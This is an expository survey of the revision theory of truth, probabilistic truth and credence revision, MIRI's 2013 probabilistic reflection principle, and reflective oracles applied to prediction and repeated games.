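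The sequence therefore continues beyond the finite stages, with its stages numbered by the ordinals. Stage ω comes after every finite stage and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Stage ω × 2 comes after all of these, and the numbering continues without end. Stages such as ω and ω × 2 are called limit stages because they have no stage immediately before them. The revision rule works on the hypothesis from the previous stage, so the theory needs a separate policy for limit stages.

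All versions of the theory agree that a sentence that is stable up to a limit stage keeps its value there. At ω every member of the series is true, and at ω + 1 E becomes true. Kripke could simply pool all earlier verdicts, because his construction never withdraws one. Here the liar reaches ω without a settled value, and the founders of the theory treated such sentences differently:

- Herzberger counts them all as not true.
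- Gupta's original policy of 1982 gives them back the value they had in the starting hypothesis.
- Belnap allows either value, and a different choice at each limit stage. Gupta and Belnap's book adopts this policy.

Belnap chose his policy because he saw no justification for treating unstable sentences the same way at every limit. The choice of policy affects the verdicts. Suppose that one of two separate liars starts as true and the other as not true. They have opposite values at every finite stage. Under Herzberger's policy both are not true at ω, so they change value together from then on, and "The first liar is true if and only if the second is" becomes stably true. Gupta's original policy restores their opposite values at every limit, which makes the same sentence stably false. Belnap's policy allows both kinds of sequence and others, so neither relation between the liars holds in all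 of them. The philosopher Aladdin Yaqūb considered Belnap's policy too permissive. Because the two liars have nothing to do with each other, he regarded any sequence in which they stably agree as an artefact, and he proposed constraints linking different limit stages to exclude it.

### What the theory counts as valid

No starting hypothesis is privileged, and under Belnap's policy each one leads to many revision sequences. To keep verdicts from depending on a guess, Gupta and Belnap look for what all the sequences have in common. Their system T* counts a sentence as valid if it is stably true in every sequence. Their system T# requires only that it be nearly stably true in every sequence, which means its value may change after a limit stage if it settles again within finitely many stages. S* and S# are the corresponding systems for circular definitions in general, such as the definition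 of a club member.

The difference matters for the principle "The negation of φ is true if and only if φ is not true". Belnap's policy permits a hypothesis at ω that counts both the liar and its negation as true. Revising this hypothesis makes the liar's instance of the principle false at ω + 1. The next revision makes it true again, and it remains true until the next limit stage, where the same thing can happen. The instance is only nearly stable, so T# validates it but T* does not. The same holds for the principle that "φ and ψ" is true exactly when both parts are, and for the corresponding principle for "or".

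T* has a different advantage. Gupta and Belnap objected that in Kripke's least fixed point, "Every sentence is true or not true" is undefined even when the language contains no vicious reference, and they claimed that revision theories avoid such problems. In 2010 the logician Philip Kremer found that without vicious reference, truth always behaves classically under T* but not always under T#. He also found that it always behaves classically under a variant of Kripke's theory that uses supervaluation. Gupta and Belnap did not commit themselves to either T* or T#.

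Kremer proved in 1993 that for some circular definitions, no algorithm can list all the sentences that S* counts as valid. The same is true of S#. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, logicians have found complete sets of rules for restricted versions that use only finite revision sequences. These are the versions a program could reason with, but they cannot reach E's verdict by going through ω.

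A further objection concerns circular sentences that have exactly one consistent solution. Löwe, in *Revision Forever!*, a survey of the method, discusses a pair of this kind:

- P: At least one of P and Q is false.
- Q: Both P and Q are false.

The only consistent assignment makes P true and Q false. A sequence that starts with this assignment keeps it, and one that starts with P false and Q true reaches it after one revision. But if both start as true, they alternate between both false and both true. Belnap's policy allows the sequence to return to this cycle after every limit stage, so in some sequences P is not stably true. The philosopher Roy Cook used a larger example of the same type to argue that the theory has counterintuitive consequences.

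Gupta and Belnap knew of the problem and proposed admitting only "fully varied" sequences, in which every hypothesis that agrees with the sequence's stable verdicts appears at some stage. A sequence that cycled forever would have no stable verdicts on P and Q, so it would have to include the consistent assignment at some stage, after which it could never return to the cycle. This gives the intuitive answer, but Löwe worries that an account of something as basic as truth should not depend on such details. He suggests that philosophers stop condensing the sequences into a single list of verdicts and treat the sequences themselves as the analysis. The liar then has no stable assignment and the truth-teller has two, a difference that is lost when both are labeled "undefined". Kripke's larger fixed points also distinguish the two, but they do not describe how someone who starts with a wrong guess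 reaches a stable answer or fails to.

### Probabilities from how often a sentence is true

Unstable sentences also differ in how much of the time they are true. One might be true at every second stage and another at two stages out of every three. The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb used this to assign them probabilities. At stage n, the relative frequency of φ is

(the number of stages before n at which φ holds) ÷ n,

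and the probability of φ is the value that this approaches as n grows. The liar gets probability 1/2. A sentence that keeps repeating the pattern true, true, false gets 2/3.

For some sentences the frequency never converges. If a sentence changes value only at stages 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, each run of a single value is twice as long as all the earlier stages combined. The frequency therefore keeps rising to at least 2/3 and falling to at most 1/3. Leitgeb handles such cases with a Banach limit, a generalised limit that assigns a value to every bounded sequence of numbers. Dropping the first term of a sequence does not change that value.

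This construction satisfies a probabilistic version of the truth schema, which Leitgeb (2008), in *On the Probabilistic Convention T*, introduced:

Pr(φ) = Pr(T⟨φ⟩), for every sentence φ.

φ and T⟨φ⟩ are true with the same frequency in the limit because T⟨φ⟩ repeats the values of φ one stage later, which changes the frequency over n stages by at most 1/n. Tarski's theorem rules out a classical language in which φ and T⟨φ⟩ always have the same truth value, but they can still have the same probability. The convention that Pr(T⟨φ⟩) = Pr(φ) also fixes the probability of the liar λ at 1/2, because λ is equivalent to ¬T⟨λ⟩ and so Pr(λ) = 1 − Pr(T⟨λ⟩) = 1 − Pr(λ). Leitgeb proved that the convention is consistent, provided that probabilities have to add up only for finitely many alternatives.

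Leitgeb's original version can give E, the sentence about the endless series, probability 0 because it stops before ω. Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb (2018), in *Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth*, extended the idea to transfinite sequences. A frequency among infinitely many stages is not well defined, so they take finite samples of stages from anywhere in the sequence and calculate the frequency of φ in each. The probability of φ is r if, for every margin of error, enough samples have a frequency within that margin of r. An ultrafilter specifies which collections of samples are "enough", in a way that gives every sentence a probability. If it favours samples made up of long runs of consecutive stages, Probabilistic Convention T still holds.

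Campbell-Moore and colleagues then had to decide which stages should count. Counting all of them gives weight to stages that contain plain mistakes, such as those before ω at which E is not true. Ignoring everything up to an arbitrary point might discard information. Under Herzberger's limit policy, the whole sequence eventually enters a repeating pattern known as the Grand Loop. Campbell-Moore and colleagues lean towards ignoring all stages before the loop and counting every stage within one pass of it equally. E is true throughout the loop, so it gets probability 1, while the liar still gets 1/2.

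They call the results semantic probabilities and distinguish them from credences. A sentence such as "The coin landed heads" has the same truth value at every stage after the start, so its semantic probability is 0 or 1, whatever anyone knows about the coin. They suggest that a rational agent's credences might have to be weighted averages of semantic probabilities. An agent that knew the liar's semantic probability is 1/2 would then have credence 1/2 in the liar.

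### Revising the credence itself

Semantic probabilities of this kind apply to a language whose only circular word is "true". The sentence π is true if and only if the agent's credence in π is below 1/2. To deal with π, the hypotheses must also assign a credence to every sentence, and revision must change these credences. Campbell-Moore develops two ways to do this in her thesis.

In one version, the agent's credence in φ at each stage is the relative frequency with which φ has held so far. Starting with credence 0 in π gives the following sequence:

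| Stage | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in π | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 3/7 |
| Does π hold? | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

The credence converges to 1/2 because π is true when the credence is below 1/2, which raises the next credence, and false otherwise, which lowers it. If the sentence names some other threshold r, such as 0.2, the credence converges to r. But 1/2 is not a fixed point, because a credence of exactly 1/2 makes π false. After ω the count begins again. The credence at ω is 1/2, so π is false there. The next credences are 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, and the sequence again converges to 1/2.

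Like the semantic probabilities, this version cannot represent an agent who is unsure about a coin, or several agents who are unsure about one another, because the frequency with which "The coin landed heads" holds is 0 or 1.

The other version uses the weighted possible worlds from Campbell-Moore's Kripkean models. The agent's credence in φ at the next stage is the total weight of the worlds where φ holds at the current stage. In the urn example, an agent told that the ball is not yellow has credence 1/2 in blue from stage 1 and is certain of this credence from stage 2. This version correctly represents both uncertainty about the world and knowledge of one's own mind, and every credence is a single number rather than a range.

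With π, however, the agent does worse under the rule based on worlds than under the frequency rule. Once the agent's credences come from the rule based on worlds, π again has the same value at all the worlds the agent considers possible, so its credence in π alternates between 0 and 1. The frequency rule damps these swings because each new stage counts for less than the one before, whereas the rule based on worlds uses only the present stage. Forecasters who repeatedly update a published prediction face a similar choice between jumping to the new value and moving gradually towards it. Like the Kripkean models, this theory represents a self-defeating prediction only as π.

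### Limits that preserve closed properties

The usual limit policies constrain credences too little. Under the frequency rule and the starting hypothesis used earlier, the credence in "'2 + 2 = 4' is true" goes 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. It approaches 1 but never settles on a value. A policy that preserves only settled values therefore allows any credence at ω, even 0.

To solve this problem, *Limits in the Revision Theory* (Campbell-Moore, 2018) proposes that a limit stage preserve every closed property that the hypotheses before it have all had from some stage onward. A property is closed if hypotheses that have it can never converge to one that lacks it. For example, "The credence in φ is at least 0.9" and "The credences in φ and its negation sum to 1" are closed. "The credence in φ is below 1" is not closed, because the credences 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on are all below 1 but converge to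 1.

In the example, the credence is at least 0.9 from some stage onward, at least 0.99 from a later stage onward, and so on for every number below 1. All these properties are closed, so the credence at ω must have all of them and therefore must be 1. By the same reasoning, π has credence 1/2 at ω under the frequency rule.

Coherence is also a closed property, so if the revision rule produces coherent credences at ordinary stages, they remain coherent at limit stages without any further requirement. The proposal also improves the revision theory of truth. "Exactly one of φ and its negation is true" is closed, so a limit hypothesis can no longer count both the liar and its negation as true. This removes the failure that made T* reject the principle about negation. The limit hypothesis must count one of the two as true, but can count either.

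Campbell-Moore proves that a suitable limit hypothesis always exists for both truth and credence. The proof depends on the axiom of choice and gives no method for finding such a hypothesis. She therefore uses the policy to test whether a given sequence is acceptable, not to construct one. This is enough for a logician who wants to know what all acceptable sequences have in common, but a machine could not use the policy to calculate its own credences at ω.

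In the version based on possible worlds, the credence in π keeps alternating between 0 and 1. The property "the credence in π is 0 or 1" is closed, so preserving every closed property forces the credence at ω to be 0 or 1, although 1/2 seems a better summary of the alternation. Campbell-Moore calls this result debatable and suggests that one could preserve only closed properties that are also convex, meaning that any weighted average of two hypotheses with the property also has it. That would permit a credence of 1/2.

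Probabilistic Convention T also fails in this version. With a single possible world, after the first few stages, one of the credences in λ and T⟨λ⟩ is always 0 and the other is 1, and the strong policy requires them to differ at ω as well. Campbell-Moore shows in her thesis that a weaker policy restores the convention. It sets each credence at a limit stage to a Banach limit, extended to transfinite sequences, of the earlier credences. The credences at limit stages are then coherent and satisfy the convention, and both λ and π get credence 1/2 there, which summarises the earlier swings. When the agent re-evaluates at ω + 1, however, the credence in each returns to 0 or 1.

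### The same method in other fields

Löwe argues that researchers in several fields have reinvented the revision method. Kripke's process eventually reaches a fixed point because it only adds verdicts. If a process can also withdraw them, it may never reach one, so the natural alternative is to look at what keeps recurring. Stephan Kreutzer arrived at essentially the same approach as Gupta and Belnap while studying logics of repeated definition on infinite structures. Hartry Field's solution to the liar paradox uses similar ideas, and Philip Welch proved that the sentences it counts as ultimately true are exactly Herzberger's stable truths. Löwe also finds related ideas in the theory of infinite-time Turing machines, idealised computers that can keep running after infinitely many steps. André Chapuis applied revision to rational choice in games, where each player's best action depends on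 what the others will do. Games often have more than one equilibrium, which Löwe compares to sentences with more than one stable assignment.

Löwe also sketches how the method could describe changes of belief. Suppose an agent believes p and "if p then q", and then learns that q is false. The method keeps q false and applies the revision rule to the other two beliefs. This has two stable outcomes, which are also the only consistent ones: the agent keeps p and gives up the conditional, or gives up p and keeps the conditional. Löwe leaves the choice between them to the context. The revision rule cannot make that choice because it copies the value of p from one stage to the next, so p, like the truth-teller, has no support except the value it already has.

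## Probabilistic reflection: near-exact knowledge of one's own probabilities

Under the revision theory's frequency rule, the credence in π approaches 1/2 but cannot stay there. In 2013 MIRI published *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, a draft paper by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. In it, 1/2 becomes a stable credence because the agent's knowledge of that credence is very slightly inexact. The paper keeps classical logic and gives every sentence a single credence. They were not satisfied with Kripke's gaps, because his language has no predicate that picks out the undefined sentences and because many useful properties become undefined along with the liar. They argued that most meaningful claims already call for probabilities, so an agent loses very little if some self-referential sentences get intermediate values too.

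Yudkowsky explained the motive in his announcement, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). By Löb's theorem, a consistent mathematical system cannot prove its own soundness, only the soundness of weaker ones. An AI that built only successors it could prove sound would therefore have to make each one mathematically weaker than the last. He and his coauthors hoped that an agent could trust its own reasoning if it expressed that trust in probabilities. They spent a week-long workshop proving that successive versions of Christiano's idea could not work, then found a promising one the day after the workshop was due to end. Yudkowsky said they had not yet shown whether this version solved the problem of successors.

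### Coherent credences over sentences

An assignment P of credences to the sentences of a language is coherent, as Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, defines it, if

- tautologies have credence 1;
- logically equivalent sentences have the same credence;
- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ), for all sentences φ and ψ.

If φ is a tautology, the last condition says that the credences in ψ and its negation sum to 1.

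The same assignments can also be described using models, which are interpretations of the language that make every sentence either true or false. An assignment P is coherent exactly when there is a probability distribution over models in which each sentence φ is true with probability P(φ). *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, a reader's guide to the paper, sketches how to construct this distribution from P. The procedure goes through a list of all sentences and builds up a theory at random. If the theory does not yet settle a sentence φ, the procedure adds φ with a probability equal to the credence in φ given everything added so far, and otherwise adds its negation. The finished theory settles every sentence and contains φ with probability P(φ). Since each consistent theory has a model, this gives the required distribution over models. These models play the same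 role as the weighted worlds in Campbell-Moore's theory, except that every sentence has a truth value in every model.

Coherence is a demanding ideal because a coherent agent that is certain of the axioms of arithmetic is also certain of everything that follows from them. Such an agent is certain of the 10^100th digit of pi, whereas Yuan points out that most people would give a credence of about 1/10 to each possible value. The 2013 theorem is about coherent agents of this kind, which are uncertain only about questions that their axioms leave open.

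### Near-exact self-knowledge

Let P(φ) be the agent's actual credence in φ, and let P⟨φ⟩ be the expression in the agent's own language that stands for this credence. Exact self-knowledge would require the following for every sentence φ and every rational number a:

- if P(φ) ≥ a, the agent is certain that P⟨φ⟩ ≥ a;
- if P(φ) < a, the agent is certain that P⟨φ⟩ < a.

No coherent agent can meet both requirements. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence γ that is true if and only if P⟨γ⟩ < 0.3. If P(γ) is below 0.3, the agent is certain of this and therefore certain of γ, so P(γ) is 1, which is a contradiction. If P(γ) is at least 0.3, the agent is certain of this and therefore certain that γ is false, so P(γ) is 0, which is also a contradiction.

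The probabilistic reflection principle of Christiano and his co-authors uses only strict inequalities:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P⟨φ⟩ < b) = 1,

for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b. An agent whose credence in rain is 0.62 is certain that this credence is between 0.61 and 0.63, between 0.6199 and 0.6201, and so on for any margin. It need not be certain that the credence is exactly 0.62.

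With this small change, the agent can consistently assign a credence to γ. A credence below 0.3 would still make the agent certain that γ is true, and a credence above 0.3 would make it certain that γ is false, so neither is possible. At exactly 0.3, the agent is certain that its credence is above 0.2999 and below 0.30001, but it can't infer from the principle whether its credence is below 0.3. Since γ is equivalent to "P⟨γ⟩ < 0.3", the agent must have the same credence in both. It therefore has credence 0.3 that P⟨γ⟩ is slightly below 0.3, and credence 0.7 that P⟨γ⟩ is exactly 0.3 or slightly above. These beliefs are coherent and give the agent no reason to revise its credence in γ.

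"Slightly" here means by less than any positive rational number. No ordinary number is below 0.3 but above 0.29, 0.299, 0.2999 and so on. But first-order theories of numbers also have nonstandard models, which contain infinitesimals, numbers greater than 0 but smaller than every positive rational number. γ is true only in these nonstandard models.

The principle also limits how wrong the agent can be about itself. If the agent gives any positive credence to the claim that P⟨φ⟩ is between a and b inclusive, then P(φ) really is in that range, because otherwise the agent would be certain that it was not. But the agent can be certain and mistaken about the endpoints themselves. Consider "My credence in this sentence is below 1". If the credence were below 1, the agent would be certain of that and so of the sentence, which would make the credence 1. The credence is therefore 1, yet the agent is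 certain that it is below 1. A commenter on Yudkowsky's announcement found this example troubling. The reply was that the agent can be wrong about its credences by an infinitesimal amount, so one should not expect its exact statements about them to be well behaved.

### Why such an assignment exists

Showing that a single assignment can satisfy the principle for all sentences at once requires a separate proof. Christiano and his co-authors proved that such an assignment exists for any consistent theory T that can express arithmetic and whose axioms do not mention P⟨·⟩. They did this by showing that there is a fixed point among the candidate assignments.

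Let A be the set of coherent assignments, over the language that includes P⟨·⟩, that give every axiom of T credence 1. One can think of each assignment as a point with infinitely many coordinates, one for each sentence. The set A has three properties:

- It is not empty, because T has a model, and giving credence 1 to whatever is true in that model and 0 to the rest is coherent.
- It is convex, because a weighted average of two coherent assignments that are certain of T is itself coherent and certain of T.
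- It is compact, which roughly means that it has no missing edges and that its points cannot run off to infinity. Every coordinate is from 0 to 1, and coherence is a closed property in Campbell-Moore's sense, so limits of coherent assignments are coherent.

Next, for each assignment Q in A, let f(Q) be the set of assignments in A that describe Q correctly, meaning that they give credence 1 to "a < P⟨φ⟩ < b" whenever Q(φ) is strictly between a and b. The set f(Q) can have many members because assignments that meet this condition can still give different credences to other sentences. The principle holds for P exactly when P is in f(P), that is, when P describes itself correctly.

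The mathematician Shizuo Kakutani proved that a set-valued map of this kind has such a point if it meets certain conditions. His theorem covers spaces with finitely many dimensions, and a commenter pointed out that the proof needs the extension to infinitely many by Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg. In addition to the three properties of A, the theorem requires three properties of f:

- Each f(Q) must be non-empty. To find a member, take a model of T and interpret P⟨·⟩ as Q itself. Every correct description of Q is then true in the model. The axioms of T cannot conflict with this interpretation because they do not mention P⟨·⟩.
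- Each f(Q) must be convex. If two assignments both give a description credence 1, so does any weighted average of them.
- The graph of f must be closed. If Q₁, Q₂ and so on converge to Q, and correct descriptions of them P₁, P₂ and so on converge to P, then P must describe Q correctly.

The closed-graph condition requires strict inequalities. If Q(φ) is strictly between a and b, then Qₙ(φ) is too from some n onward. The corresponding Pₙ give credence 1 to "a < P⟨φ⟩ < b", and so does their limit P. The argument fails if "at most" replaces "below". The credences 0.31, 0.301, 0.3001 and so on are all above 0.3, so their correct descriptions give credence 0 to "P⟨φ⟩ is at most 0.3". But their limit is exactly 0.3, and a correct description of it would have to give that claim credence 1. The researchers tried closed intervals for some time without success.

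For the sentence γ, one can draw the map as a response function. If Q(γ) is below 0.3, every assignment in f(Q) gives γ credence 1, and if Q(γ) is above 0.3, every one gives it credence 0. At exactly 0.3 they can give it any credence from 0 to 1. The graph therefore has a vertical line at 0.3 where the response function of a threshold circuit has a jump, and this line crosses the diagonal at 0.3. (Reflective oracles fill the jump in much the same way, by answering at random.)

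### The truth-teller and Curry's paradox

For the corresponding truth-teller, "My credence in this sentence is above 0.3", the graph goes up instead of down and meets the diagonal in three places. Maurmann (2014), in *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, showed that the principle excludes every credence except 0, 0.3 and 1, but could not narrow these down. All three are possible, because Kakutani's conditions still hold if we admit only assignments that give the truth-teller a particular one of these credences. The theory therefore allows several values and gives no reason to prefer one, as with Kripke's larger fixed points. The reversed light has only two fixed points. The truth-teller has a third, at 0.3, because the agent can be unsure which side of the threshold its credence is on.

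Maurmann had hoped to settle the matter with a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem, which in ordinary logic shows that a sentence asserting its own provability is provable. The attempt failed at a step closely related to Curry's paradox. Consider the sentence "If my credence in this sentence is above 0, then my credence in '0 = 1' is 1". The agent is certain that its credence in "0 = 1" is below 1, so the sentence amounts to "My credence in this sentence is 0". Any positive credence would make the agent certain that the sentence is false, so the credence must be 0. The sentence is therefore true, and the next step in Curry's argument would be for the agent to accept it and derive the absurd conclusion. The agent cannot take this step because it would have to recognise that its credence is exactly 0, when it is certain that the credence is infinitesimally above 0.

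### Tarski's theorem and the dispute over definability

The result gives the language a nearly accurate way to talk about the agent's beliefs, but Tarski's theorem still prevents the language from defining truth. Credences differ from truth values, since an agent's credence that a coin landed heads can be 1/2 even though the coin landed one way or the other. MIRI described the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. The paper ends with the claim that tolerating an infinitesimal error overcomes the obstacles raised by the liar, and that Tarski's theorem holds, in a sense, only because complete certainty requires infinite precision. This fairly describes how the result treats γ.

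The essay *Infinitesimally False* tries to get around Tarski's theorem more directly, using infinitesimals. It starts from a logic devised by Jan Łukasiewicz in which truth comes in degrees from 0 to 1. The liar sentence has degree 1/2, and every finite collection of self-referential sentences can be assigned degrees consistently because negation and the other connectives are continuous. Greg Restall found in 1994 that an infinite collection can still produce a paradox. The essay proposes infinitesimal degrees of truth to block Restall's argument, but leaves open whether the resulting theory contains its own truth predicate.

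A commenter on Yudkowsky's announcement raised a different objection to the 2013 result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions*, Tarski concluded that a definition of truth for a language requires an essentially stronger metalanguage. The commenter suspected that the new theorem introduces a metalanguage unnoticed. The theorem adds the symbol P⟨·⟩ to the language and proves that some assignment fits the symbol, but it does not give a formula of the original language that defines the assignment. The commenter also thought the theorem might be trivial, because the draft stated the principle only for sentences without the new symbol, and an assignment that used only the values 0 and 1 would satisfy that version.

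The reply was that the narrow wording was a typographical error and that the proof also covers sentences containing P⟨·⟩. Including them makes the theorem non-trivial, since "My credence in this sentence is below 0.5" cannot have credence 0 or 1. This answers the charge of triviality but not the objection about definability. Christiano later asked, as a separate problem, whether a formula could define a coherent assignment that satisfies the principle for that same formula.

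We can define a coherent assignment of probabilities if we don't also require self-knowledge. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) does this for arithmetic by extending the axioms to a complete theory. Sentences in the theory get credence 1 and all others get 0, and mixing several such assignments gives values in between. Tarski's theorem does not rule this out, because the complete theory can contain false statements about numbers, as long as they are consistent with the axioms.

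### A definable assignment that describes itself

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Sam Eisenstat answered Christiano's question in *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* (2015). Their formula describes the output of a procedure, and the assignment's beliefs about itself are beliefs about what this procedure outputs. The main difficulty is keeping each f(Q) non-empty. For example, if T could prove that the procedure gives some sentence credence 0.4, no coherent assignment certain of T could correctly describe a candidate Q that gave the sentence 0.7.

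Benson-Tilsen and Eisenstat therefore designed the procedure so that T can prove almost nothing about its output:

1. Search for a proof in T that the procedure does not produce some particular finite pattern of outputs. If there is one, produce that very pattern.
2. If there is no such proof, output the values of a coherent assignment that satisfies the reflection principle for this procedure.

If T is consistent, there is no such proof. If there were one, T could also prove that the procedure finds it and produces the pattern, which contradicts the proof's conclusion. So the procedure always reaches step 2. Because T cannot rule out any finite pattern, T is compatible with a correct description of every Q. Kakutani's theorem then applies as before.

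An ordinary computer cannot carry out the procedure, because it requires a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether any given program will eventually stop. The assignment is therefore limit-computable, meaning that an ordinary program can print a series of estimates that eventually settle on the right answer to any chosen precision, but there is no general way to tell when they have settled. Not much improvement is possible, because a program that could compute a coherent assignment over a theory as strong as arithmetic could also separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which no program can do.

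The result answers the definability part of the objection because a formula of arithmetic now specifies the credences, although the proof that it works uses stronger mathematics. However, T contains almost no information about the agent's credences, which Benson-Tilsen and Eisenstat say weakens the main reason for wanting a definable assignment. A commenter on their post was less concerned, arguing that an agent without dogmatic false beliefs about itself could learn its credences by observing them. The agent also can't know that the principle holds in general. An Alignment Forum post on reflective probabilistic logic proves that the agent cannot even give positive credence to the claim that it is coherent and satisfies a version of the principle stated in its own language.

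### Predictions and decisions

The original theorem does not directly apply to the light, because T cannot mention the agent's credence and a description of the circuit does. A commenter suggested allowing any axioms that are compatible with every possible description of a coherent assignment, and one of the authors agreed that this should work. The circuit satisfies this condition because, whatever credence the agent has, the light can be on or off to match. A coherent agent can then know the circuit, know its own credences to any precision short of exactness, and have credence 1/2 that the light will turn on.

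But the circuit reads the actual number, so if the forecaster announces exactly 1/2, the light stays off. Anyone who sees the announcement and knows the circuit can predict this with certainty. The forecaster cannot, because it has credence 1/2 that its own number is infinitesimally below 1/2. The theory gives the forecaster a definite number to announce, where Kripke's gives only a range, but that number is still not a correct prediction.

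The principle also does little to ensure good decisions, as a commenter on Yudkowsky's announcement showed with an example. Let G be the sentence "My credence in this sentence is below 0.1", so that the agent's credence in G is 0.1. Option A pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, while option B pays 5. A should therefore be worth 9. But suppose the agent is certain it will choose B. Its credence in choosing A is then 0, which it can treat as infinitesimal. The principle puts no useful limit on the ratio of two infinitesimals, so the agent can believe that G is more likely than not given that it chooses A. A then appears to be worth less than 5, so the agent chooses B, as it was certain it would, and never discovers the mistake.

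### Van Fraassen's reflection principle

Philosophers usually associate the name "reflection principle" with a different idea, which Bas van Fraassen introduced in 1984. It concerns how an agent's credences today should relate to its credences tomorrow:

P_today(φ | P_tomorrow(φ) = r) = r.

On the supposition that your credence in rain will be 0.8 tomorrow, it should be 0.8 today. This reflection principle treats your future self as an expert to whom you should defer. Critics replied with cases like that of Ulysses, who knew that the Sirens' song would impair his judgement and so had good reason not to adopt the opinions he would then hold. Van Fraassen (1995) answered these critics and generalised the principle, but Spohn (2023) considers it now well known that the principle holds only under restrictions.

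The 2013 principle concerns what an agent knows about its present credences and does not require it to defer to anyone. Ulysses could satisfy it even while listening to the Sirens, provided he knew accurately what his deranged opinions were. An agent that satisfies it may also be unable to defer to its own present credences. The agent that considers γ has credence 0.3 that P⟨γ⟩ is below 0.3. Conditional on P⟨γ⟩ being below 0.3, deference would limit its credence in γ to at most 0.3, but its credence is 1 because γ is then certainly true.

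## Reflective oracles and logical inductors: self-prediction for machines

The 2013 theorem concerns the credences of an ideal agent, not a program that could compute them. A program that tries to predict itself by running a copy of itself has a more basic problem, because the copy runs another copy, and so on without end. Two programs that simulate each other have the same problem. A program with a reflective oracle avoids this regress by consulting the oracle about its own behaviour instead of running a copy. A logical inductor avoids it by learning its own probabilities over many rounds.

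### The oracle's answer rule

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015. The programs in their theory can toss coins and can consult the oracle. A query consists of a program T, an input x and a rational number p, and it asks:

Is the probability that T outputs 1 on input x greater than p?

T may consult the same oracle, so the oracle has to be right about programs whose behaviour depends on its own answers. Suppose first that T always halts and outputs 0 or 1, and let q be its probability of outputting 1. Then the rule is:

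- if q > p, the oracle answers yes;
- if q < p, the oracle answers no;
- if q = p, the oracle may answer at random, with any fixed probability of yes.

The oracle uses fresh randomness each time, so at an exact tie the same query can get different answers.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) works through a "liar" machine adapted from the earlier papers. A theorem of Stephen Kleene allows the program M to access its own source code, much as the diagonal lemma allows a sentence to refer to itself. M queries the oracle on whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no.

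Let c be the probability that the oracle answers yes. M then outputs 1 with probability 1 − c, and there are three cases:

- If 1 − c is greater than 1/2, the oracle must always answer yes. Then c = 1, and M never outputs 1, which is a contradiction.
- If 1 − c is less than 1/2, the oracle must always answer no. Then c = 0, and M always outputs 1, which is also a contradiction.
- If 1 − c is exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer at random, and c = 1/2 is consistent.

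Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query with a fair coin toss. If M asked about the threshold 0.3 instead, it would have to output 1 with probability 0.3, so the oracle would have to answer yes with probability 0.7. (A program that outputs 1 after yes and 0 after no corresponds to the truth-teller. It can consistently output 1 with probability 0, 1/2 or 1, and the rule does not determine which.)

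If M controls a light that turns on when M outputs 1, the prediction 1/2 is correct in the ordinary sense, because the light turns on in half of all runs. It was not correct for the original light because that circuit reads the exact number, while M receives only a yes or a no, which is random at the threshold.

No program in the theory can get around this by finding q exactly. A program can estimate q by binary search, asking first about 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer. Ten queries narrow q down to an interval of length 1/1024. If a threshold equals q, the answer is random, but either answer leaves q as an endpoint of the remaining interval, so the search still converges. However, it never establishes that q is exactly 1/2, so a circuit that compares the exact value of q with 1/2 is not among the programs that the oracle covers. Reflective oracles do not give a correct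 prediction for the original light, which nobody could build in the world they describe.

### Programs that never halt

Some programs run forever, at least for some results of their coin tosses, and no algorithm can pick out all those that do. The full rule covers them too. It requires a number q for each program and input such that

(probability of outputting 1) ≤ q ≤ 1 − (probability of outputting 0),

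and the oracle compares p with this q. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2 and otherwise runs forever. The number q can then be anything from 0.5 to 0.8. The oracle in effect divides the missing 0.3 between the two outputs. For a program that never halts and never consults the oracle, q can be anything from 0 to 1.

Because of this, every program in the theory corresponds to a proper probability distribution over outputs. Binary search finds q without running the program, so another program can produce outputs with the completed probabilities. However, the division is arbitrary. Meulemans and colleagues count it as a departure from the usual theory of ideal prediction, since the oracle can give weight to outputs that no program produces.

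The proof that reflective oracles exist uses the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem, as the proof of the 2013 theorem did, and gives no way of finding one. In 2016 Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, like the self-describing assignment of Benson-Tilsen and Eisenstat. Their result covered programs that output single bits, and Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues extended it to programs with any finite set of possible outputs in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024). Not all reflective oracles are limit-computable, because the arbitrary values of q for programs that never halt can encode any information. Wyeth and colleagues note that any probability distribution over sequences is computable with the help of some reflective oracle.

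### Players who predict one another

The extension to more outputs matters because Wyeth and colleagues use the oracle for games in which players have many possible moves. They study the "grain of truth" problem, which the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised in 1993. A player who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule learns to predict the other players if the player's initial beliefs give their actual strategies positive probability. But the other players are also choosing their best strategies based on similar beliefs. It is hard to find a large class of strategies that contains the best strategies for players who believe that everyone's strategy comes from that class.

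The class of all computable strategies fails because the best reply to a mixture of them is in general not computable. Wyeth and colleagues show that the class of strategies computable with a reflective oracle succeeds. In a known game repeated forever, players using these strategies eventually play nearly as they would in a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. A player whose next move is predictable loses, so players who care mainly about the present round end up choosing each side with a probability of about 1/2.

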